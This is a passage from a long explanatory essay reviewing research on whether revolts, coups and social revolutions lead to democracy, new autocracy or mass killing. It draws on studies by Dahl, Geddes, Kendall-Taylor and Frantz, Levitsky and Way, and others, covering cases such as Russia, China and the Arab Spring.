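They then tested whether one estimate could describe all 120 years. They fitted the model to the early years, refitted it as they added later ones, and compared each result with the result for the whole period. If the relationship were stable, the differences would stay within known limits, but from the 1940s onwards they were outside those limits much of the time. The sharpest break came around 1989.

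They then let the coefficient change smoothly over the years, which gives a curve instead of a single number, and re-estimated the curve on many random resamples of the data to measure its uncertainty. Letting the effect of mobilisation vary improved the model much more than doing the same for income, population or years of autocracy.

For most of the twentieth century, the curve is indistinguishable from zero. It becomes clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaks just before 2000, and then declines, becoming indistinguishable from zero again by about 2014. It also jumps early in the twentieth century, but Dahl and colleagues attribute that to the small number of cases.

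A zero on this curve means that dictatorships with mass campaigns were not detectably more likely to become democracies than similar dictatorships without them. Some may still have become democracies after protests. Transitions are rare, so a modest effect could go undetected.

The result held up in several checks. A cut-off at 0.4 counts a move from 0.39 to 0.41 as a transition but ignores a move from 0.10 to 0.38, so Dahl and colleagues repeated the analysis counting any rise of more than 0.1. The curve kept its shape, although the period of clear effect was somewhat shorter. They also changed the outcomes of randomly chosen campaigns. The peak flattened noticeably only after more than 20 successes from the peak years were changed to failures, whereas changing about ten failures after 2010 to successes largely removed the decline, so the decline is the less secure finding.

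Removing a ruler is easier than establishing democracy, and mass mobilisation was linked to it for much longer. For most of the twentieth century, rulers who faced mass campaigns were more likely to lose power. From 1945 until the mid-1990s, coup attempts were also more common after such campaigns. So during much of the Cold War, protest often destabilised a dictatorship without producing a democracy. The link with the removal of rulers disappears around 2010, and in the most recent years of the data, mass protest predicts neither democracy nor the fall of the ruler.

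Dahl and colleagues found that the common explanations don't fit the timing. Protest didn't just move to less promising countries, since dictatorships with campaigns were poorer than other dictatorships in the 1990s but richer in the 2010s, and leaving out any one region doesn't remove the peak or the decline in protest's success. Campaigns shrank during the years when protest worked best and grew again after 2010. This counts against Chenoweth's explanation, though Chenoweth measures campaign size as a share of the population and Dahl and colleagues use the number of people. Social media might explain a decline after 2011, but it can't explain why protest seldom brought democracy in the 1960s.

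Dahl and colleagues suspect that the explanation involves elites and foreign powers. In the 1980s the United States pressed Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, to call early elections, and his government then collapsed. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened communist control in eastern Europe, and lenders sometimes made loans to African governments conditional on elections. After 2011 dictators faced less foreign pressure. Washington avoided calling the army's 2013 takeover in Egypt a coup and temporarily withheld only part of its aid, and China offered some rulers money without democratic conditions. The timing fits this explanation, but they haven't tested it directly and describe their examples as suggestive.

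### What this does to a single rate

The historical success rate of revolts depends heavily on the period chosen. In the first section's invented example, half of the revolts succeeded, and five shocks in 100 led to a worse regime through revolt. If only the success rate changes, the number of such shocks in 100 becomes 6.5 with the 65 per cent rate of the 1990s, 3.4 with the 34 per cent rate of the 2010s, and 0.8 with the rate for armed revolts in the 2010s.

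The 51 per cent average success rate for unarmed campaigns since 1900 combines periods in which campaigns seem to have worked differently, so it is a poor guide to either the 1950s or the 2010s. Evidence about what follows a successful revolt has the same problem, because many successes date from around the end of the Cold War, when elites and foreign governments were unusually open to democracy.

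Using the most recent rate is sensible but not very safe, because 63 of Chenoweth's campaigns had not finished when the count closed, and the conditions that changed around 1980 and 2010 could change again. *Countering Autocratization*, from Harvard's Ash Center, which houses the Lab, lists South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh as recent successes, and Hong Kong, Georgia and Venezuela as places where movements have struggled. In Bangladesh protesters drove out the prime minister in 2024, whereas in South Korea and Guatemala they were defending existing elections and institutions.

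The rates also come mostly from revolts against dictators or foreign rulers. Dahl and colleagues excluded every country already above 0.4, so their curve doesn't apply directly to an established democracy. None of these catalogues covers the third kind of revolt, a populist election victory.

### After a failed revolt

A failed revolt can still leave people worse off, most immediately through killing. Governments used some form of lethal violence against 92 per cent of unarmed campaigns since 2007, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, according to Peace Science Digest. Mass killings are less common, occurring in 23 per cent of unarmed campaigns and 68 per cent of armed ones between 1955 and 2013. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, also found that unarmed campaigns suffered far fewer deaths per head. These figures cover campaigns that won as well as those that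 lost, so they may understate the danger of losing.

It is harder to establish whether surviving regimes become more repressive in the long run. Dahl and colleagues compared average physical repression in dictatorships with and without mass campaigns, using a V-Dem rating that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most repressive. Dictatorships with campaigns averaged 0.78 in the 1970s, against 0.68 for those without, but by the 2010s they averaged 0.45 against 0.51. Protest may have softened some of these regimes, but people may also find it easier to protest where the police are less brutal. A national average can also miss a crackdown on a single movement.

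Individual cases give more detail than the averages about what can follow a failed revolt. In Bahrain the monarchy crushed the 2011 protests and its ruling coalition stayed together. In China the party replaced Zhao, who had opposed the use of troops, with Jiang Zemin, so the reformers lost their most senior ally when the protest failed. These studies don't measure how often a failed revolt leaves a harsher regime, and we can't estimate a rate from these examples.

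Some governments survive by making promises. After Sudan's uprising of 2018 and 2019, the army removed President Omar al-Bashir and agreed to a transition to democracy, but in 2021 it dissolved the joint council overseeing it and took back control. Egypt's rulers promised elections in 2011 and then excluded many of the candidates. Acemoglu and Robinson's model, described earlier, predicts that such promises may not outlast the threat of revolt. Dahl and colleagues think such tactics may help explain why protest now achieves less, but they couldn't measure the bargaining because much of it happens in private.

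A revolt that fails can still lead to change later. Harvard Magazine reports that, in Chenoweth and Stephan's data, unarmed campaigns were ten times more likely than armed ones to lead to democracy within five years, even if they failed at first. That estimate relies on the data behind their disputed book and averages over 1900 to 2006, so it may be too hopeful for a movement that fails today. Poland's communist government used martial law to suppress the trade union movement Solidarity in 1981, then lost a partly free election to it in 1989, after Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government.

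## What replaces a fallen dictatorship

When a dictator falls, the old regime may survive under a new leader, another autocracy may replace it, or the country may become a democracy. The most cited figures on how often each happens come from Geddes and colleagues' catalogue of 280 autocracies.

### Fewer than one in four

Geddes and colleagues gave every regime an exact start and end date. In their scheme, an autocracy begins when someone takes power by any means other than a reasonably fair, competitive election, when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition, or when the army keeps a popular party off the ballot. It ends when the opposition wins a competitive election and takes office, when force brings in a group with different rules, or when the rulers themselves change who can lead.

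About 45 per cent of leadership changes in these autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of those endings led to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore brought democracy.

Most of the 100 leadership changes did not involve a revolution, so this figure is not the success rate of revolutions. For example, Ali Khamenei's succession after Khomeini died in office in 1989 counts as a leadership change that did not bring democracy. The 45 cases in which the regime ended are a better guide to what follows a regime's fall. Somewhat under half of them led to democracy, though they include coups and lost elections as well as revolts.

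### Force and elections

Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five regimes forced out by invaders, soldiers, insurgents or crowds gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. They also sorted the endings by the number of people killed, and the peaceful ones led to democracy more often.

Part of the gap between coerced and uncoerced endings follows from the definitions. An election ends an autocracy in this catalogue only if the opposition wins and takes office, and a government that wins power in a fair, competitive election normally counts as democratic, so an ending by election is almost automatically a move to democracy. After an uprising, the country still has to hold a fair election before it counts as democratic.

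The labels also describe how the regime ended, which can hide what started the process. In her 1999 article, Geddes noted that popular protest was the main reason rulers agreed to negotiate in several east European and African countries. If a ruler gives in to the crowds, holds an election and loses it, the ending counts as uncoerced, even though a revolt caused it. The one-in-five figure therefore probably understates what protest has achieved.

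Rulers who expect exile, prison or death after losing power are also the least likely to negotiate. Of personal strongmen who lost power, 69 per cent met one of these fates, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of party regimes. A strongman therefore has good reason to hold on until someone forces him out. The countries where this happens may have poor chances of democracy anyway, and Geddes and colleagues caution that their simple comparison doesn't control for such differences.

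### Popular uprisings on their own

The coerced group is too broad to show what happens after an uprising, because it combines uprisings with coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, separated the two. They took the political scientist Milan Svolik's record of how autocratic leaders left office, which ended in 2008, and extended it to 2012. They count only mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots that drove a leader out as revolts, and put coups and civil wars in separate categories.

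Democracy followed 45 per cent of these popular uprisings between 1946 and 2012, but only 10 per cent of successful coups and 20 per cent of all departures. (This is a different figure from the 45 per cent of leadership changes that ended a regime.) The overall rate for coerced endings can be low even when the rate for uprisings is much higher, if coups far outnumber uprisings. For example, if coups removed 40 leaders and uprisings removed four, these rates would produce four democracies after the coups and about two after the uprisings, or six in 44 countries (14 per cent).

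The 45 per cent figure rests on few cases, because uprisings accounted for only 4 per cent of departures during the Cold War and 12 per cent afterwards. Timing also favours uprisings in a comparison with coups. Coups were most common in the 1960s and 1970s, when they removed about half of all autocrats who lost power and new democracies were scarce. A larger share of the uprisings came after 1989, when almost any kind of ending had become more likely to lead to democracy.

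The other 55 per cent didn't all lead to new dictatorships, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted the departures of leaders, including those where the old regime carried on under someone else. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, they add that uprisings large enough to threaten a ruler are usually violent, and that violence lowers the chance of democracy afterwards. Even so, by their count, nearly half of the uprisings that removed a dictator led to democracy.

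### Juntas, parties and strongmen

The kind of dictatorship that fell also mattered. From 1946 to 2010, only military regimes gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy, according to Geddes and colleagues. Among the main types, personal dictatorships gave way to democracy least often, although monarchies did so even less often, in only one country out of eight.

Geddes found in her 1999 article that, since 1945, 31 per cent of the endings of military rule had led to stable democracies, and another 43 per cent to democracies that were short-lived, unstable or closed to important groups. Of the personal dictatorships that fell, 16 per cent gave way to stable democracies and 49 per cent to new autocracies. Countries under military rule tended to be richer, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller, statistically significant difference remained when she controlled for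 economic development.

Her explanation is that soldiers usually leave by negotiation, because they can return to the barracks, while coups and other violence tend to end personal rule. A strongman also weakens the army and the party so that neither can challenge him, leaving the country with few organisations able to negotiate or enforce a transition. But countries may also get strongmen because their institutions were already weak, and Geddes and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

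The prospects for democracy improved after the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2010, about two-thirds of the party regimes that fell gave way to democracy, as did about half of the personal dictatorships. The collapse of communism contributed greatly to this. Of the communist countries that survived and the new states that formed when others broke up, 61 per cent became democracies.

Geddes and colleagues used these rates to set expectations for the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. By 2014 four regimes had fallen. Tunisia and Egypt had been party regimes, so each had about a 67 per cent chance of democracy. Libya and Yemen had been personal dictatorships, so each had a 50 per cent chance. Adding the four chances gives an expected 2.3 democracies. Only Tunisia became one, and its president, Kais Saied, suspended the parliament in 2021.

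Even if the rates were right and the four outcomes were independent, there would be about a one-in-five chance of getting at most one democracy. So the result is disappointing but doesn't refute the rates. Geddes and colleagues had also warned that the violence in these countries made democracy less likely than the averages implied.

### Why other counts disagree

In 1999 Geddes published a tally of the 85 authoritarian regimes that had ended since 1974. Thirty had been followed by democracies that were still in place and mostly stable, nine by democracies that soon collapsed, and eight by systems that held elections but were very unstable or shut out important groups. Four had been followed by warlordism and 34 by new authoritarian regimes.

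Whether democracy or autocracy was the more common outcome depends on how one counts short-lived and flawed democracies. Lasting democracies made up 35 per cent of the outcomes and new autocracies 40 per cent. Including the short-lived and flawed democracies raises the democratic share to 55 per cent. The tally starts in 1974, so it misses most of the coups of the early Cold War. It also leaves out monarchies, regimes that lasted less than three years and countries that became independent after 1990. The Iranian revolution, which overthrew a monarchy, is therefore not among the 85 endings.

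In *Authoritarian Regimes*, a study of 191 countries from 1972 to 2003, Hadenius and Teorell (2006) found that when an authoritarian regime changed, another authoritarian regime followed 77 per cent of the time and democracy only 23 per cent.

The main reason is that they sort regimes by their formal institutions, such as whether a country is a monarchy, is under military rule, or allows one party or several to stand in elections. A change from one type to another ends a regime in their data, even if the same people stay in charge. For example, they class Fidel Castro's Cuba as a rebel regime from 1959 until a new constitution set up one-party elections in 1976, and as a one-party state after that, although Castro ruled throughout. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by which group holds power, so they do not count 1976 as the end of one.

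Hadenius and Teorell's method also counts extra changes on the way to democracy. Suppose a one-party state legalises opposition parties, but the ruling party keeps winning easily. Later it faces closer contests, and finally the country becomes a democracy. If each step counts as a change of regime, the country has gone through three changes, two of which led to another authoritarian regime. If every country took this route, 67 per cent of changes would lead to another authoritarian regime, although every country would end up democratic. Hadenius and Teorell found that authoritarian systems with several competing parties were the usual stepping stone to democracy.

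The most recent of these counts is Del Panta (2019), a case-by-case review of the years 2000 to 2015. Of 32 autocracies that broke down, 21 gave way to another autocracy and 11 to democracy.

| What counts as an ending | Period | To democracy | To another autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new group takes power or the basic rules change | 1946–2010 | under half | over half |
| Much the same, without monarchies, very short regimes or new states | 1974–1998 | 35% lasting, 55% with flawed or failed ones | 40% |
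| A change in formal institutions | 1972–2003 | 23% | 77% |
| A breakdown identified case by case | 2000–2015 | 34% | 66% |

Del Panta's result is worrying because it covers years when, judging by the post-1990 figures, democracy should have been the more likely outcome. Del Panta classified regimes differently, which may explain some of the gap. But the result is also consistent with a real decline in democratic outcomes after the 1990s, and the estimates by Dahl and colleagues in the previous section show the link between protest and democracy weakening after about 2000. If there was such a decline, the encouraging rates for 1990 to 2010 come largely from the first half of that period.

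### Are some coups good for democracy?

Coups matter to the question of revolt because the army often completes an overthrow that protesters started. In Egypt in 2011, there were mass protests, but the army took over when Mubarak left. A data set has to record such a case as either an uprising or a coup, and the choice affects the success rate of both.

Soldiers who overthrow a dictator usually promise elections, and sometimes hold them. In Niger, coups in 1999 and 2010 both led to elected governments. The economist Paul Collier argued in 2009 that coups, and the threat of them, could do much to promote democracy. The political scientists Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell later reported statistical evidence that coups made democracy more likely, and suggested that even a failed coup could help by showing a ruler that he was losing the army.

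George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright tested the idea in a 2016 study, which they summarised for the political science website Good Authority. They looked only at coups against dictatorships, reasoning that a coup against an elected government can't be good for democracy even if elections soon resume.

| What followed a successful coup | During the Cold War | After it |
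|---|---|---|
| A new dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Democracy | 12% | 40% |
| The same regime with a new leader | 32% | 10% |

The share of coups that led to democracy more than tripled after the Cold War, possibly because foreign donors began to threaten aid cuts unless coup leaders held elections. But successful coups had become rare by then. The study lists only 19 against dictatorships between 1990 and 2014, so one case could change a percentage based on them by about five points.

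Derpanopoulos and his co-authors then compared the years during and just after a coup with the same regime's other years, which removes any lasting differences between countries. They found that a successful coup clearly raised the chance of a new dictatorship, by 19 per cent during the Cold War and 27 per cent after it. They found no effect on democracy during the Cold War and a positive one afterwards, but the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

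Their disagreement with Thyne and Powell is mostly about military regimes, which routinely change leaders by coup and also tend to give way to democracy for other reasons. Argentina's military regime, which began in 1966, lost two of its three leaders to coups, the second in 1971, and handed power to elected civilians in 1973. A study that looks for democracy within two years of a coup would link the 1971 coup to the 1973 handover, although the officers might have stepped down anyway. When Derpanopoulos and his co-authors reran Thyne and Powell's analysis with a control for military rule, the apparent benefit of coups was no longer reliable. Only 6 per cent of failed coups led to democracy and 3 per cent to a new dictatorship.

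Public protest around a coup may explain some of the difference between cases. Dahl and Gleditsch, in *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, agree that coups in general have no consistent link with democracy. Portugal's 1974 coup led to democratic reform, while rule in Equatorial Guinea became harsher after a coup attempt in the late 1960s. Dahl and Gleditsch find that coups accompanied by popular mobilisation tend to make democracy more likely, and that successful coups without it tend to make a country more autocratic. People may also be more willing to protest where a transition already looks likely, so mobilisation may not cause all of this effect.

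Niger's second "good coup" gave the country about 12 years of elected government, until soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023.

### Was the new dictatorship worse?

All these tallies record whether an autocracy followed, but not whether life under it was worse. General Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote, Uganda's civilian ruler, in 1971. Polity gave their governments similar scores because neither faced much restraint, but Amin's government killed at least tens of thousands of people.

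Hadenius and Teorell's data give some idea of how much a new autocracy can differ from the one it replaces. They rated political freedom from 0 to 10 by averaging Polity scores with ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation, and counted only countries above 7.5 as democracies. Ordinary one-party states averaged 1.4 and ordinary military regimes 1.9. Systems that allowed several parties averaged 4.0 where one party dominated and 5.5 where competition was closer.

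One-party states most often became dominant-party systems or military regimes, and military regimes most often became systems with several competing parties. Judging by the averages, most of these changes would have brought more freedom, with the move from military rule to a competitive multiparty system adding about 3.6 points, but all of them are counted in the 77 per cent. Regimes set up by victorious rebels usually moved toward less freedom. They averaged 2.3 and mostly became one-party states, which averaged 1.4. These averages come from different sets of countries, so they only suggest what happened within any one country.

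There is a direct before-and-after comparison of repression, but only for coups. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors compared the year before each coup with the year after it, using an index of how badly states treat their citizens that adjusts for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time. Repression rose after coups that installed a new dictatorship, and the rise was larger after the Cold War. Repression fell after coups that led to democracy, but the fall was clear only after the Cold War.

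They also counted civilians killed by governments and their supporters in the 12 months before and after 49 coup attempts since 1990. Killings fell after only one of the 49, but in many of these countries the count was already zero and could not fall. The coups that led to democracy had no recorded killings before or after. For every type of coup except a reshuffle of leaders, the median change was zero, and the researchers say they can't be statistically confident that killings rose.

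The evidence from the yearly index is firmer, but one year is a short time to judge a regime. In Guinea, Captain Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, the day after the long-time ruler Lansana Conté died. Many people welcomed the change at first, but in September 2009 security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest against the new government. After one year, the coup had clearly made things worse. An aide shot and wounded Camara that December. In late 2010 Guineans elected Alpha Condé, a veteran opposition leader, as president, and he held office until soldiers overthrew him in 2021.

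## What armed social revolutions leave behind

Armed social revolutions best fit the claim that revolts make things worse, if the measure is political freedom or state killing. They set out to remake the class structure as well as the government. Russia's revolution of 1917 and the Chinese communists' victory in 1949 qualify, but Tunisia's 2011 uprising does not, because it left most property with its owners.

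### Less freedom and more equality

Beissinger catalogued 345 attempted revolutions, counting an episode when demands to remove the regime turned into a mass siege of the government (Thomson 2023, in a review of *The Revolutionary City*). He told Laczó that less than a quarter of them were social revolutions. That is at most 86, and fewer still won power and had the chance to govern.

Where they did win, he found enormous losses of political freedom and more political killing. The new regimes were also exceptionally good at creating political order and brought high levels of social equality.

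To measure these effects, Beissinger used V-Dem's ratings of civil liberties, political killing, the rule of law and how evenly resources are shared. For most outcomes, he compared countries where a revolution had succeeded with matched countries that looked similar in the data. For income inequality and corruption, he compared successful revolutions with failed ones. Matching guards against blaming a revolution for a trend that also affected other countries. It works less well when the countries differ in ways the data miss, and a country whose army has just dissolved is probably in more trouble than the one it is matched with.

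Freedom could fall a long way even though neither the tsar nor China's Nationalists were democrats, because a weak autocracy controls less of people's lives than a strong one. From 1906 Russia had legal opposition parties, newspapers that criticised ministers and an elected parliament with little power. By the mid-1920s it had one legal party and no independent press. *The Black Book of Communism* (1997), which is strongly critical of communist rule, puts the tsarist state's political executions at just under 4,000 between 1825 and 1917. The Soviet secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938.

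"Order" here means that few people managed to challenge the government, not that life was safe. Soviet Ukraine was orderly in this sense in 1933, when millions of its people starved.

In *What's New in Revolutions?*, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow admires Beissinger's book but doubts that revolutions fit so neatly into types. He points out that Russia's 1905 revolution, usually counted with the agrarian ones, began when troops attacked a peaceful demonstration in St Petersburg. The events of 1917 also started with city crowds. So the averages for social revolutions probably describe the clear cases, such as China, better than the mixed ones.

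### How a revolution builds a party-state

In a party-state, a single party controls the army, the police, the courts and usually the economy. Russia and China both became party-states, in different ways.

Armed social revolutions usually start when the old state falls apart, often because of a war. Chirot recalls in The American Interest that Lenin, the leader of Russia's Bolsheviks, despaired in 1913 of seeing a revolution unless the tsar and the Austrian emperor were stupid enough to fight each other. They went to war the next year. In March 1917 soldiers in the capital joined crowds protesting about bread, and the tsar abdicated. In China the last dynasty fell in 1912, and within a few years regional warlords had divided the country.

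When no army can control the whole country, rivals fight for power. Russia's moderates took over first but kept the country in the war, and the Bolsheviks overthrew them in November 1917 with hardly any forces outside the main cities. The Bolsheviks then won only about a quarter of the vote for an assembly to write a constitution, and Lenin's government closed the assembly after one day. Civil war spread over the following months.

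In China, the stronger Nationalists turned on their communist allies in Shanghai in April 1927 and killed many of them. The survivors retreated to the countryside. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Mark Beissinger on Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022), Beissinger says they fought for 21 years from areas the government could barely reach before they captured the cities. Chirot thinks that as late as 1937, just before Japan invaded, the communists looked unlikely to survive.

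Long wars favour disciplined organisations. Beissinger pointed out to Laczó that years of fighting allow a movement to select its members and teach them its ideology. By the time the Chinese communists won, the party's leaders and its generals were largely the same people. The Bolsheviks had to build this kind of organisation after they took power. They set up a secret police force, the Cheka, within weeks, built the Red Army from very little, and attached political commissars to its units to watch the officers. According to an article from the University of Toronto, military danger pushes revolutionary leaders to build unified parties with military-style discipline and police forces they can trust to crack down on opponents.

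Revolutionaries also make many of their own enemies. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), the political scientist Lucan Way argues that Lenin, Stalin and Mao lashed out at the capitalist world, and that the armed reaction they provoked helped their regimes last. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land and refused to pay Russia's foreign debts. Britain, France, Japan and the United States sent troops to Russia and backed the White armies against the Bolsheviks. Levitsky and Way count 20 autocracies since 1900 that came out of a social revolution, 17 of which went on to fight a civil or foreign war.

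Provoking such enemies is risky. Hungary's communist republic of 1919 lasted about four months before Romanian troops defeated it. The Khmer Rouge took over Cambodia in 1975 and attacked Vietnam, whose army drove them from power in January 1979.

Levitsky and Way argue that if the regime survives, it comes out of the fighting with three advantages. Its leaders stick together because they share a dangerous enemy, its soldiers and police are part of the revolutionary movement, and the parties, landowners and churches that might have organised an opposition are gone or much weaker. Ordinary dictators usually face a split in the leadership, a coup or a mass uprising, and these advantages protect against all three.

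This explains how such regimes can outlast their crimes. Stalin purged most of the Soviet Union's senior officers in 1937 and 1938, and in 1941 the German invasion destroyed whole Soviet armies in a few weeks, but nobody tried to remove him. Mao stayed in power after the worst famine of the twentieth century. When students filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989, the army followed orders and opened fire. The Toronto article suggests one reason is that leaders who won power through large-scale violence are more willing to use it again in public.

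### Mexico, Cuba and Bolivia

Other social revolutions took a milder course, so Russia and China don't show what always happens.

In Mexico, moderate reformers replaced the dictator Porfirio Díaz in 1911, and the army murdered their president two years later. The civil war that followed destroyed the old army and weakened the landowners. But the winners had no shared ideology, and they often bargained with their opponents when a reform became too difficult. They founded a ruling party only in 1929. The regime held power until 2000, longer than the Soviet one, and killed far fewer people than Stalin's or Mao's. It could still be brutal, and its forces shot student protesters in Mexico City in 1968.

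Fidel Castro took Havana in 1959 at the head of a small guerrilla army, and Cuba's Communist Party took its final form only in 1965. The threat of American invasion helped consolidate the regime, much as civil war had in Russia, and Cuba's armed forces grew from about 5,000 to 300,000. The regime shut down the opposition press, jailed its critics and executed hundreds of people in its first months, but it neither purged its own leaders on Stalin's scale nor caused a famine.

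Bolivia's revolutionaries nationalised the main tin mines and handed out land after 1952, then softened their programme, partly because they depended on American aid. They avoided a civil war, and in 1964 the army overthrew them. If Levitsky and Way are right, the revolutionaries' restraint is one reason they fell. That would complicate the claim about worse regimes, because social revolutions that moderate early tend to disappear, so the harsher ones make up more of the regimes that survive for decades and that people remember.

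### How long revolutionary regimes last

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compared 355 autocracies since 1900. After controlling for income, economic growth, population and oil and gas production, it found that regimes that grew out of a social revolution were about 74 per cent less likely than other autocracies to collapse in a given year. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few revolutionary regimes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 87 per cent.

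A lower yearly risk of breakdown makes a large difference over decades. The 355 regimes had 300 breakdowns in 5,723 regime-years, or about 5.2 per cent a year. A 74 per cent lower risk for revolutionary regimes would be about 1.4 per cent a year. If both rates stayed constant, about 20 per cent of ordinary autocracies and 66 per cent of revolutionary ones would survive for 30 years. The actual figures are close, at 19 and 71 per cent. According to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change*, revolutionary autocracies lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 for the rest.

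Lachapelle and colleagues also tried to break their own result:

| Version of the analysis | How much lower the yearly risk of collapse is |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 74% |
| Comparing only regimes within the same country | 79% |
| Adding two that died within months (Finland 1918, Hungary 1919) | 65% |
| Controlling for type of dictatorship | 61% |
| Leaving out the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes | 53% |
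| Leaving out those six and controlling for type of dictatorship | 29%, but could be chance |

The six are Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria. Leaving out the strongest cases is bound to weaken a pattern, and controlling for party rule removes part of the effect if revolutionary regimes last because revolutions create strong parties. Even so, a handful of countries account for much of the finding. The comparison within countries is more reassuring because it sets the Soviet Union against other Russian autocracies and China's Communist Party against the Nationalists, which rules out the explanation that some countries simply have long-lived governments.

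The evidence is weaker for the mechanism than for the result. Revolutionary regimes had about a 43 per cent lower annual risk of a coup attempt, which fits the idea of a loyal army. The World reports that they also had larger militaries on average. Lachapelle and colleagues compared six revolutionary countries with artificial twins, each a weighted blend of other countries that had followed a similar path before the revolution. Only Cuba's army grew much larger than its twin's, by about 13 soldiers per 1,000 people. Rwanda's was slightly larger, and those of Iran, Nicaragua, Cambodia and China were about the same or smaller, though China's twin was a poor match.

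We can't use this study to estimate how often social revolutions lead to dictatorship, because the researchers started from a list of autocracies. A social revolution that led straight to democracy would not be on that list. Levitsky and Way argue that no such revolutions exist, because nobody can seize the property of powerful groups and overturn their way of life without heavy coercion.

Chirot argues in The American Interest that all radical revolutions eventually become corrupt, because a dictatorship that has silenced its critics has nobody left to expose officials who steal. He gives Angola and Algeria as examples. Both are among the 20 revolutionary autocracies, and their regimes have remained durable long after losing most of their idealism.

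### Mass killing and war

Most of the deaths in Russia and China came after the revolutionaries had won. The Russian civil war and the famine that followed it killed millions. Between 1930 and 1933, Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain, causing a famine that killed five to nine million people by most estimates. In China, the party executed about 700,000 people, by its own count, in its campaign against "counterrevolutionaries" in the early 1950s. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise rapidly, caused a famine between 1959 and 1961. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million, and many demographers put it near 30 million.

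People disagree about how much of this to blame on the revolution and how much on the leader. Another leader might have stopped the Great Leap sooner. But a government needs unusual control to take grain from hundreds of millions of villagers while they starve. The communists had that control because the revolution had destroyed the landlords, clan elders and independent newspapers that might have resisted or raised the alarm.

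Nam Kyu Kim (2018) found in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* that, between 1955 and 2004, leaders who had come to power through revolution were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a mass killing of political opponents. He argues that revolutions favour people who are committed to remaking society, willing to take risks and convinced that violence works, and that the struggle leaves them with an organisation disciplined enough to carry out a massacre. His data start too late to include Stalin or the Chinese executions of the early 1950s, but they do include Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a fifth of the population or more, in under four years.

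Revolutions are also associated with war, which harms neighbouring countries too. Levitsky and Way report that revolutionary governments are nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in a war. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2015), Jeff Colgan and Jessica Weeks found that the higher risk of war came mainly from revolutions that ended in the personal rule of one man. They argue that revolutions tend to bring ambitious risk-takers to power, and that a strong party can restrain or remove such a leader. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody in Iraq was in a position to remove Saddam Hussein after he invaded Iran.

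Even a strong party can't always restrain its leader, however. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised Mao's Great Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him, and the famine went on for two more years.

### What defenders can point to

Defenders of these revolutions usually point first to the stronger states they created. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Skocpol compared France, Russia and China and argued that all three revolutions produced governments that were more centralised, more bureaucratic and better able to mobilise ordinary people than the monarchies they replaced. She aimed to explain revolutions and did not claim that the results were worth the deaths. But the increase in state power was real. Germany defeated Russia in the First World War and lost to the Soviet Union in the Second. China went from warlords and foreign occupation to a government that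 could fight the United States to a stalemate in Korea within four years of taking power.

Schooling and health improved too. About 28 per cent of people aged 9 to 49 could read in the Russian Empire's census of 1897, and 87 per cent could in the Soviet census of 1939. Some of that gain would have come anyway, because Russian primary schools were expanding quickly before 1914. In China, Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues (2015) estimate that life expectancy rose from 35–40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, one of the fastest sustained rises on record. The government vaccinated people, improved sanitation and trained large numbers of village health workers.

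Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen made the strongest version of this argument in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). They compared China with India, which was also huge and poor in the late 1940s but became a democracy. They credited India's free press and opposition parties with preventing a famine on the scale of the Great Leap. But India's ordinary death rate stayed much higher than China's. They estimated that this difference amounted to about 3.9 million extra deaths a year from everyday poverty and disease, or about 31 million every eight years, compared with 29.5 million deaths in China's famine.

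Their argument depends heavily on treating India as the counterfactual. Taiwan, where the Nationalists ruled after losing the civil war, had a life expectancy of about 72 by 1980, but it started well ahead of the mainland, so it is not a fair comparison either. Without the revolution, China might have ended up between India and Taiwan, or might have remained in civil war. No one can settle this from the death rates alone, but anyone who counts the famine against the revolution should also count the extra years of life in its favor.

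Peasants gained less from the redistribution of land than revolutionaries had promised. By official figures, about 300 million Chinese villagers received land in the reform that ended in the early 1950s, while mobs and party tribunals killed perhaps one or two million landlords and others. By the end of 1956 the party had moved nearly all of that land into collectives. Russian peasants seized the estates in 1917 and 1918 and lost control of them about 12 years later. Peasants kept more of their gains after Mexico's gentler revolution. President Lázaro Cárdenas gave villages about 18 million hectares in the 1930s, and many villages were still farming that land half a century later.

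Incomes did become much more equal. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that the richest tenth of Russians received almost half of all income in 1905 and between a fifth and a quarter of it under Soviet rule. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that violence on this scale caused most of history's large falls in inequality. But income figures make the Soviet Union look more equal than it was, because they leave out officials' access to special shops, clinics and holiday homes.

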